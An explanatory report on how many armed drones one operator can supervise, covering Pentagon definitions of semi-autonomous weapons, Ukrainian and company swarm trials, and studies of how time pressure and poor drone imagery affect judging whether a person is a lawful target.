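# Human supervision ratios and time for target discrimination in semi-autonomous weapons

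## What are supervision ratios and target discrimination?

A supervision ratio is the number of unmanned systems that one operator supervises at the same time. Target discrimination means judging whether an attacker may lawfully strike the person or object that a sensor shows. When one soldier watches several armed machines and approves their attacks, each added machine draws on the attention the soldier needs to judge targets. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) wrote *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a Predator or Shadow drone needed a crew of two, and the Pentagon was already asking under what conditions one pilot could control several aircraft at once.

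Suppose an operator is watching video feeds from six loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that can circle an area before diving on a target. The six are circling over a road outside a village when two of them, within a few seconds of each other, request approval to strike. One feed shows two figures carrying long objects towards a line of trees. The other shows a man on the ground beside a burnt-out truck, moving one arm. He may be a fighter taking cover, or one whom an earlier strike wounded too badly to go on fighting, in which case nobody may attack him. While the operator zooms in on the truck, the two figures get closer to the trees, where the camera will lose them, and nobody is watching the other four feeds.

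### Three counts that pass for one ratio

Vehicles per operator, simultaneous engagements per operator, and approvals per operator per hour are different measures that are easy to confuse. In the example, the operator supervises six vehicles and has two engagements open at once. An open engagement is an attack that awaits a decision or that the operator could still call off. The hourly count includes every request the operator must answer, whether the answer is yes or no, and it depends on how busy the road is. One request every 90 seconds makes 40 per hour.

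The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles one person supervises. It is easy to find on an organisation chart, but it is a poor guide to the time available for a decision, because "supervising" a vehicle can mean very different work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected simulator studies of one person supervising several vehicles and found that the maximum number a person could manage ranged from one to twelve. The twelve were Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew and navigated automatically, so the operator dealt only with the mission as a whole. The operator who managed a single drone had no automated help with navigation or the sensor. The researchers doubted that such figures could be compared meaningfully.

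Swarms raise the number of vehicles per person even further. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission operations, reports that one person supervised 100 air and ground robots in field trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how, on one team in the same programme, a commander drew up the mission plan and a swarm operator turned it into tactics. A single tactic can move many robots, so supervising 100 vehicles does not necessarily require a separate decision for each one.

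The time available for each decision follows from the other two counts. An operator who does nothing but answer *A* requests an hour has an average of 3,600/*A* seconds for each, or 90 seconds at 40 requests an hour. The actual time is shorter because the operator also has to watch the remaining feeds and talk to other people. Requests also arrive in bunches, and when two engagements are open at once, the operator has to divide attention between them or leave one waiting, whatever the hourly average. The request rate depends on where the munitions are as well as how many there are. Six over empty forest might produce one request in an afternoon, while two over a contested crossroads could produce dozens in an hour.

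The number of vehicles matters because more vehicles search more ground and bring in more requests. Fan-out is the usual estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that this estimate fell by up to 67 per cent when it included the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator.

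Two laboratory studies, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) and *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), isolated the effect of request rate. Volunteers ran a simulated mission to find, track and destroy targets while software prompted them to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (120, 80 or 30 prompts an hour). Rapid replanning raised workload and made the whole system perform worse. In the 2012 study, the 29 volunteers could change the interval with a dial, but higher starting rates were still associated with worse performance. Many left the dial alone, and among those who began at 30 seconds, the median interval over the session was still 30 seconds. The prompts concerned plans, and although the volunteers also approved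 every weapon launch, the experimenters did not vary the launch rate, so the result applies to strike approvals by analogy, though a close one.

### Who selects the target

Whether a munition has to wait for approval depends on the type of weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the most widely cited definitions. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in its last seconds of flight, but the operator must still choose the targets.

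That choice can cover more than one target. The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who selects a formation of five tanks therefore makes one decision that may release five munitions, and a log would show one approval. An army could reduce its approvals per hour by having operators select groups, without reducing the number of objects that somebody ought to check.

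A target group can also scatter before the weapons arrive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have dispersed to seek cover. The definition leaves unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. The Pentagon's examples of groups are aircraft, tanks and ships. Applying the definition to people would be harder, since a group of fighters may include a medic or someone who has just dropped a rifle.

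Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets and attack them after somebody has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain that because the environment triggers the weapon, the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves but are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

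A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack until an operator selects a target, while an operator-supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. These official categories correspond roughly to the popular terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop", according to Just Security. Engineers call the first arrangement management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, and the second management by exception, in which it acts after a set time unless the operator vetoes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the American Patriot air-defence missile as a warning about management by exception. Patriot crews in the Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, with confusing displays and too little training. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

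The same drone can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop, so a buyer cannot tell which applies by inspecting the hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. American policy bans neither arrangement. In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise each engagement. He was wrong, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the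 Pentagon to update the directive.

### Lawful targets and protected people

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank, an ammunition store or an enemy soldier who is fighting is a lawful target. The law protects medics, aid workers, and civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. It also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have clearly shown that they want to surrender or because wounds have disabled them. A wounded fighter who keeps firing is still a lawful target.

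An operator therefore needs to recognise more than a uniform or a rifle. The man beside the truck may have been a lawful target two minutes ago and may be a protected person now, even though he is wearing the same clothes and has the same weapon next to him. The difference is in his condition and conduct, which a camera may show poorly. The ICRC warns that the low-resolution analogue cameras on many first-person-view drones, which are cheap drones that a pilot steers through a front-facing camera, often make it hard to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. They also make it hard to see whether civilians are nearby.

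### From detection to strike

American forces divide an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of a well-known case. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. it had left a large crater. Most of that hour passed before the bomber turned. A loitering munition is already overhead, so its flight to the target is shorter, which leaves less time for somebody to learn something new and call off the attack.

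In the roadside example, finding means that the camera or its software picks out a shape next to the truck. Fixing means working out exactly where and what it is, and discrimination begins at this step. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data, may supply a label such as "person", but that label does not show whether the person is protected. Tracking keeps the sensor on him, which helps with discrimination because it gives the operator time to see whether he crawls towards the rifle or away from it.

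At the target step, the operator decides whether to approve the strike. The operator's judgement has to be good enough by then, because the law requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target before striking it. Up to this point, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can also easily prevent a strike by withholding approval, which leaves the munition circling.

Once a strike is approved, the operator must act to stop it, and whether that works depends on the weapon and the radio link. Some munitions let the operator abort during the approach. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 left the operator in charge until the final dive, and could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link. "Fire and forget" missiles offer less opportunity to abort, so their users try to launch them in such a way that the seeker, once it switches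 on, will probably detect only the chosen target. Discrimination ought to continue for as long as an abort is possible, because a targeted person may surrender after the operator approves the strike, and an operator who has already turned to another request will not see it.

Assessment after a strike can only inform the next one. Survivors may be wounded and unable to fight, so using a second munition requires a new judgement, not just the approval given before the first explosion.

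Some of the judging may happen before the operator sees anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, separate three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. At the targeting stage, some militaries use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on. Those people then pass the targets to weapon operators. The approval count is the same whether the operator is making a second check on somebody else's careful work or is the only person who looks at the live picture.

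### Why armies want high ratios anyway

A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission uses three to six people to hit one target with one first-person-view drone, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (Bondar and Mande, 2026). The roles are a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. These people are expensive to train and vulnerable near the front. Bondar and Mande also argue that human operators won't keep up as data volumes grow and decisions speed up, and that software is the only solution. Governments are acting on similar reasoning. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

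In the crew that Bondar and Mande describe, the pilot, the sensor operator and the commander can each notice that a man by a truck is not getting up. When one person supervises several drones instead, the army loses most of those chances to notice, unless it replaces the missing crew with other people or better software.

Every multi-vehicle study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared had automated the basic flying, which frees the operator for work such as reading imagery. But each added drone also adds imagery to read. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding several drones in ordinary language, describes the same problem with unarmed drones. More drones finish a search sooner, but each video stream needs attention. Management by consent can then overwhelm the operator with requests. Management by exception reduces this load by letting the system act when the operator doesn't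 answer, so the munition over the truck would dive if its timer ran out while the operator was still watching the trees.

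## How many systems does one operator supervise today?

Most armed drones in combat still require at least one person each. The clearest exception is a Ukrainian unit in which one pilot controls up to five heavy bomber drones and sets up the strikes one at a time. Companies have flown larger swarms on test ranges, but a swarm of 20 drones has a ratio of 20 to one only if one person runs it, and announcements often omit the number of operators.

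### Crews of two or more

The MQ-9 Reaper, a US Air Force armed drone, occupies at least two people throughout its flight. A pilot flies it and releases its weapons, while a sensor operator steers the camera and holds the targeting laser steady. An intelligence coordinator usually works with them, and analysts elsewhere watch the same video. People do all the main tasks, from flying to approving the strike, and they outnumber the aircraft.

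A much smaller drone can need a larger crew. *Bomber Crew Operations* (2025), from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, profiles three soldiers, each with a fixed position, who together operate a Vampire heavy bomber drone. American practice was still similar in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) described the current model as at least one trained operator per drone, steering it by remote control for all but the most basic tasks.

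### Ukraine

Each drone in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), which calls the raid a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from compartments hidden in cargo trucks (CSIS, *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that 117 cheap first-person-view drones destroyed or damaged around 40 warplanes.

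Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* instead describes drones with GPS, autonomy and preprogrammed targets. Both accounts could be partly true if pilots steered for part of the flight and software for the rest, but the public accounts don't settle this. Neither describes one person making strike decisions for several drones at once. The targets were also easy to recognise because they were bombers parked on military airfields, not people who might be surrendering or might be medics.

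In Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, one pilot handles up to five heavy bomber drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* explains that a bomber's target can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. If every drone in a mass raid had its own pilot, the pilots would spend most of their time on transit. The unit instead uses route-planning software to fly the bombers there and back, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up the strike.

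Whether one pilot can handle five bombers depends on how far apart they arrive. If lining up a strike takes four minutes (an assumed figure), five strikes take 20 minutes out of a round trip of at least 50. The pilot can manage that comfortably if the bombers arrive at least four minutes apart. If all five arrive together, the last one waits 16 minutes. The supervision ratio is five, but the arrangement works because the pilot normally has only one engagement open at a time.

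One drawback is that a pilot who connects for the last few minutes has not watched the target during the flight. This matters little if the target is a bunker or an ammunition store, but if it is a group of people, the pilot has to work out quickly who they are and what they have been doing.

Ukrainian units now use a similar method to deliver supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes for the whole group of drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

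The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator handles. It also doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion was making before, so the doubling is hard to interpret. Mistakes are also much less serious with cargo, since a rushed operator may waste a crate by dropping it in the wrong field, while the same haste with a bomb could kill someone. The system shows that one person can take over several drones in turn near the end of their flights, but it provides no evidence of how well that person would judge targets.

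The chief executive of Sine Engineering, which makes navigation modules, told reporters that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's present need for autonomy. With such a module, a small Mavic quadcopter flies to an observation point, works there for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only has to turn the camera and observe. Euromaidan Press reports that this lets one operator run several drones.

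Some Ukrainian units have automated more than navigation. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that small swarms running software from Swarmer, a US-based start-up, have attacked Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure, and that the drones decide among themselves which one attacks first and when. Swarmer's Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that linked drones can also exchange targets and choose the right payload. Regular soldiers might then only need to outline a mission's basic parameters.

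An operator can still select every target for such a swarm. But if software decides when to attack, the operator may not know how much time remains to recheck a target.

### What the demonstrations showed

Auterion (2026), the company whose software ran the swarm, reports that in January 2026 one operator commanded three attack drones that destroyed three targets with live anti-armour warheads at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The software handled navigation and formation, kept the drones out of each other's way and guided them to their targets.

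Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets in this experiment. If so, the formation was a semi-autonomous weapon. However, a Pentagon video of what appears to be the same test suggests that the lead drone chose the targets. It shows a lead drone and three attackers hitting three simulated tanks almost simultaneously, and a narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". The narrator may have been describing how such formations should work in future.

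The Lieber Institute points out that an enemy who misleads the lead drone in a leader-and-followers formation also misleads every follower. An operator could catch that error by checking each target separately, but may miss it if they only confirm the leader's choices.

The Florida test showed that one person can direct three armed drones on a live-fire range, where nobody has to ask whether the people around a tank are trying to surrender. It did not test whether that person can judge three targets in a village.

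Auterion has flown bigger swarms. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) reports that the company announced a swarm of 20 small quadcopters at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. A screenshot from the exercise shows an operator marking four vehicles on the video. The drones then attacked the vehicles independently. A December demonstration in Munich used eight loitering munitions and two surveillance aircraft from three manufacturers. In *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test* (Biggs, 2026), Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the company has also shown swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps.

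These figures count drones but not the people running them, so none is a supervision ratio. The Hawaii screenshot comes closest, with a single operator and four marked vehicles. Meier's claim that the software could support hundreds of drones is about how many machines its architecture allows on one network, and an operator's attention doesn't grow with the network.

Auterion has shipped more than 30,000 guidance kits to Ukraine. The shipments are good evidence that armies want its products, but they don't show that armies use swarms in combat, because a kit can guide a drone that flies alone.

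The Israeli drone-maker Aeronautics Group also says it has demonstrated one-person control of several drones, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system with the same aim, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

On 2 December 2026 the Finnish company Patria and the defence-AI laboratory NestAI showed a drone swarm called SWARMR at a closed event. Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026) describes scout and strike drones under one operator, with a human approving every engagement. The drones keep coordinating if the link to the ground fails. A human can therefore approve every engagement only if a strike drone that loses the link before receiving approval holds its fire. This rule is easy to program, but an army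 whose enemy jams every link will be tempted to change it.

### Orders in place of controls

The Pentagon wants one person to command a mixed fleet of unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In January 2026 it launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns spoken or typed orders into instructions for these vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in awards. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days.

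One example order in the guidance for companies places "crafts 1-5 in echelon left". This replaces five sets of flying commands with one sentence and involves no target discrimination. Another example tells vehicles to hold position and wait unless a threat crosses a named line. If the response to the crossing is an attack, a person or a machine has to decide what counts as a threat, and the operator may be busy elsewhere when the crossing happens.

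The guidance also requires the software to handle broken communications and to show operators what they can and cannot control, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible because a person with 20 icons on a map can easily believe that all 20 will obey a recall order when six are out of contact.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group backing the project, said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he asked for greater speed and tempo. These aims conflict when each order moves more vehicles, because the operator has more to understand and less time to do so.

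The Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It promised operators a lighter workload but gave no supervision ratio. The department will publish the competition's results only when it ends, so until then the Orchestrator is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than of current practice.

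Other projects also move the human decision earlier. *Strength in swarms* (British Army, 2026) describes a 2026 trial with American and Australian swarms in which the three countries had to agree on what a swarm may and may not do before it acts. The project team compared this to giving orders to a soldier. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a test that went further, in which a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn. People who draw a map or agree on a rule in advance can take as long as they like, but they can't see who will be there when the drone arrives.

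### Fewer pilots, or fewer people?

Ukraine has fewer people than Russia, and Euromaidan Press gives that as the reason for tying several machines to one operator. Meier told Biggs that Ukraine has a massive pool of trained first-person-view (FPV) pilots, which the United States, Britain and Germany could not create quickly. "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots," he said. Meier sells an alternative to having one pilot per drone, but both accounts agree that skilled pilots are scarce and that an army needing one for each drone will run out of pilots first.

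Sine Engineering's chief executive estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night drone that can lock on to a target costs about $700, so the swarm drone would have to do the work of three to five of them to pay for itself, not counting any savings on pilots. Sine argues that it could replace ten of the cheaper drones in hard missions.

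Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian drone company, prefers to add automatic lock-on to cheap drones that a pilot still flies by radio, and estimates that this makes them two to four times as effective. This approach uses fewer drones, but each one still has its own pilot.

Automation can also move work around without removing it. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian unmanned-systems brigade, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. Janes photographed Applied Intuition UK's pilots standing by during the company's test of an eight-vehicle swarm in April 2026. In an operation, though, AI would control the swarm and humans would decide on lethal force. The five-to-one figure for Lasar's Group counts pilots but leaves out the people who load the bombs and prepare the aircraft.

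The Orchestrator is meant to let an ordinary servicemember command a group of vehicles without special training, but Vincent reports that the Pentagon is also creating new occupational specialties and career paths for autonomous warfare. The two plans are compatible if supervising vehicles becomes harder even as flying them becomes easier.

### One tank or five people

Many of the demonstrations use armoured vehicles as targets, which makes a high ratio look easier than it would be against people. In Auterion's (2025) launch video for its swarm software, several drones attack each of two tanks. Suppose an operator marks five points on one tank and sends a drone to each with a single command. The operator has to establish that the object is an enemy tank and check for civilians nearby or crew members who have climbed out to surrender, but these checks mostly cover all five drones because they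 are going to the same place.

Now suppose the operator marks five people spread along a tree line. One may be a medic, another may be wounded, and a third may be a farmer with a spade. The operator can infer little about the second person from knowing that the first is a fighter, so each person needs a separate judgement, which can go out of date independently of the others. If each judgement takes 20 seconds, the tank takes 20 seconds and the five people take 100. When the operator finishes the fifth judgement, the first is 80 seconds old, and that person has had time to drop a rifle.

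The chance of at least one mistake also rises with the number of people an operator has to judge, unless the operator is always right. For example, if an operator is right about each person 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Nearly one such attack in four would include at least one mistake.

A commander therefore learns little about how much judgement an attack requires by counting munitions. When a single drone dives into a group of five people, somebody still has to consider all five. The four vehicles in Hawaii were an intermediate case, requiring four judgements, each about a large object with a recognisable shape.

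### The ratios side by side

Of the cases below, only the Lasar's Group bombers have been used in combat with a stated ratio of more than one bomber per pilot and a pilot who attends to each strike.

| System | Date | People and vehicles | What the human does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | In service | At least 2 people to 1 aircraft | Flies, selects the target, approves and fires | Fielded |
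| Vampire bomber, Ukraine | October 2025 | 3 people to 1 drone | Operates the bomber as a crew | Combat use, official account |
| Operation Spider's Web | June 2025 | Reportedly 1 pilot to 1 drone | Flies the drone, though accounts conflict | Combat use |
| Lasar's Group bombers | August 2026 | 1 pilot to as many as 5 drones | Connects for a few minutes to line up each strike | Combat use, press report |
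| Ukraine's multi-drone control | November 2026 | 1 operator to a group of unstated size | Marks an area, then flies the final minutes by hand | Front-line cargo use, ministry account |
| Auterion, Hawaii | November 2025 | 20 drones, operators unstated; 1 operator marked 4 vehicles | Marks targets on the video | Military exercise, company figures |
| Auterion, Munich | December 2025 | 10 drones, operators unstated | Unstated | Company demonstration |
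| Auterion, Florida | January 2026 | 1 operator to 3 attack drones | Designates targets and authorises force | Live-fire test, company account |
| Applied Intuition UK | April 2026 | 8 vehicles, with several pilots standing by | Would decide on lethal force | Test |
| Aeronautics Group, Israel | June 2026 | 1 operator to several drones | Controls the group | Company claim |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | January to November 2026 | 1 operator to a mixed fleet of unstated size | Gives orders in plain language | Prototype competition, results unpublished |
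| SWARMR, Finland | December 2026 | 1 operator to a mixed swarm | Directs the swarm; a human approves every engagement | Closed company demonstration |

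## How long does it take to tell a combatant from a protected person?

The tree-line example assumed 20 seconds per person, but there is no standard figure in the research. A trained viewer may need only a few seconds to recognise a tank, but may have to watch a man with a rifle for minutes to establish that he is a fighter and isn't surrendering. Sometimes video isn't enough to establish this, however long the viewer watches.

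### Recognising an object and judging a person

A tank has tracks, a turret and a hull of known shape. An operator who has learned these features can identify a tank by comparing them with the image, and the identification will still be right a minute later. If both armies use the same model, the operator also needs its markings or location to tell which side it belongs to.

Even this kind of recognition takes practice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 young members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The main test allowed 10 or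 7 seconds, and some of the harder pictures hid one of the three features completely, so extra time would not have revealed the answer.

Whether the law protects a person depends on status and conduct, neither of which has a fixed appearance. A civilian may carry a rifle to guard a farm, and many fighters wear no uniform. Conduct also changes from moment to moment. A single frame of a man bending over a rifle doesn't show whether he is picking it up or laying it down, so the operator needs to see the seconds before and after. Establishing context can take longer, since the operator may have to learn where a group came from and whether other villagers are using the same road. The operator needs evidence whatever degree of certainty the law requires.

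Viewers rely heavily on how a person behaves when judging whether that person is a threat. Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony, in *When the response does not match the threat*, found that an actor's posture and the presence of a weapon both affected how threatening the actor seemed, and that this impression strongly predicted the response. The impression can be wrong. In a close-combat test in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 participants with training ammunition faced role players. All 24 fired at an armed attacker, six fired at someone unarmed but aggressive, and two fired at someone unarmed and passive. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an angry civilian can be mistaken for a threat.

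Military training may help less with identifying people than with identifying aircraft. *Perception over personality in lethal force* compared how combat-trained infantry, recruits and civilians responded to clear threats, ambiguous threats and harmless people. Training made no difference to how threatening participants found each person or whether they chose to shoot. The cadets' advantage with aircraft came from a different test and may reflect how West Point selects its students rather than their training, so the contrast is only suggestive.

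### What drone video leaves out

A drone camera shows only part of a scene, and only part of the time. In *Above the law*, a study of American and Israeli strikes that went wrong, Krebs (2023) lists several things operators can miss as a result. Zooming in on one person cuts out the people nearby. Infrared sensors work at night because they show heat, but they don't show colour, including the red of the cross that marks a medical facility. If the feed has no sound, the operator can't hear someone shouting that they surrender.

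Low-resolution drone images contributed to a mistake in Gaza in January 2009, when Israeli personnel thought five men holding firewood had rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 members of the Al-Samouni family at a house where about 100 relatives had gathered after soldiers ordered them out of their own homes. The battalion on the ground could have provided information about that order, but Krebs concludes that it apparently carried less weight than the drone images.

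The view from above can also hide a person's age. In July 2014, Israeli drone operators watching a compound at Gaza's harbour mistook several running children for Hamas fighters. Two missiles killed four boys aged 10 and 11 and injured four other children. The attorney general's office later acknowledged that an observer on the ground could easily see they were children, but the Israeli state maintained that its forces could not have told this from the aerial image. One naval intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" the figures were adults.

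Between the two missiles, the drone operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about hitting civilians on the public beach beyond it. Nobody seems to have answered before the second missile struck the fleeing boys on that beach. A few more seconds could have helped if somebody had used them to answer.

In *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2017) tested how well people could judge strangers' sex and age from images taken by a small drone. They filmed a football match from the side of the pitch, with the drone no higher than 15 metres, and showed the images to people who didn't know the players. Viewers judged a player's sex correctly 63 per cent of the time from drone stills and 99 per cent of the time from ordinary face photographs. They chose the right ten-year age band 27 per cent of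 the time from the stills and 46 per cent from the photographs. All the players were men, so viewers who expected some women may have scored worse on sex, although the same expectation did not noticeably lower scores for the photographs.

In an earlier experiment with the same footage, the researchers tested whether moving pictures would help people identify the players. Sixteen members of the football group watched ten-second clips and tried to name the players. They correctly named about a third of the teammates they knew, which was no better than another group had done with stills, but they gave fewer wrong names, 9 per cent instead of 26. Seven of the sixteen appeared in the footage, and only three of them recognised themselves.

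A Reaper's camera is far better than the one on this 300-gram drone, so the figures don't apply to large military aircraft. They are more relevant to the small drones that now do much of the killing in Ukraine. Recognising a teammate also differs from recognising a surrender, which may involve a large gesture such as raised arms. But an operator who can't judge age within ten years may well mistake a boy for a fighter.

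### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Psychologists often describe a fast decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, applied a standard version of this idea, the drift diffusion model, to people deciding whether a man on a screen was holding a gun. In the model, each moment of looking adds a little evidence for or against shooting. The evidence is noisy, so the total wanders, but on average it drifts in one direction. The person shoots if the total reaches an upper threshold and holds fire if it reaches a lower one.

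Each decision to shoot or hold fire has four possible outcomes. Shooting an armed target is a hit, and failing to shoot one is a miss. Shooting an unarmed target is a false alarm, and holding fire on one is a correct rejection. For a drone operator, a hit means marking a combatant for attack, and a false alarm means marking a protected person.

Someone in a hurry moves the two thresholds closer together. The total then reaches one of them sooner, but noise is more likely to carry it to the wrong one. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off. Call the distance between the thresholds α and the average drift towards the correct one δ per second. If the person starts midway and the noise has a standard size, the model gives

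chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(αδ))

average decision time = (α / 2δ) × tanh(αδ / 2)

where exp is the exponential function and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. The time excludes what the person needs to take in the image and press a button.

Pleskac and colleagues estimated α, the separation between the decision thresholds, at 1.36 when people had 850 milliseconds to respond and at 0.99 in one of the experiments that allowed 630 milliseconds. If δ is 2, an invented value for a fairly clear image, reducing α from 1.36 to 0.99 would cut the average decision time from 0.30 to 0.19 seconds and double the error rate from 6 to 12 per cent.

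If the image is harder to read and δ falls to 0.5, keeping errors at 6 per cent requires much wider thresholds, and the average decision takes 4.8 seconds. Evidence a quarter as strong takes 16 times as long to give the same accuracy. If δ is zero because the camera can't show the feature that matters, accuracy stays at 50 per cent however long the person looks. If the evidence favours the wrong answer, looking longer makes that answer more likely.

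The model was built for single, quick choices, so applying it to minutes of surveillance is an analogy. But it does explain why extra seconds help a lot with some targets and not at all with others.

### Shoot or don't shoot

In four experiments that Pleskac and colleagues analysed, students saw a man in a street scene holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, and had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" within a time limit. The limits were 850, 630, 750 and 630 milliseconds, for groups of 56, 116, 38 and 108 students. With the 750-millisecond limit, they shot 10 to 12 per cent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 11 to 12 per cent of the armed ones. They shot unarmed Black men slightly more often than unarmed White men, and the researchers' model suggests that they were treating the man's race as evidence about the object in his hand. A drone operator could similarly treat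 clothing or a beard as evidence that someone is a combatant.

The scoring encouraged shooting by deducting 40 points for a miss but only 20 for a false alarm, and the students began each decision leaning towards "shoot". An army gives its operators a similar incentive if it reprimands them more readily for losing targets than for doubtful strikes.

Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, compared hurried and unhurried decisions and found that people required less information before deciding when they were hurried. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, a 2026 virtual-reality study, reports that earlier experiments consistently found the same trade-off in tasks other than shooting, from X-ray screening to searching for letters.

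Soldiers mistakenly shoot many more friendly figures when the target is ambiguous. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, put 79 US soldiers in a virtual-reality scene where figures walked towards them in friendly or enemy camouflage patterns that the soldiers had already learned. When the pattern was clear, they shot 11 to 12 per cent of the friendly figures. When the experimenters blended the two patterns so that only 65 per cent of the correct one remained, the soldiers leaned towards shooting and shot 27 to 29 per cent of the friendly figures.

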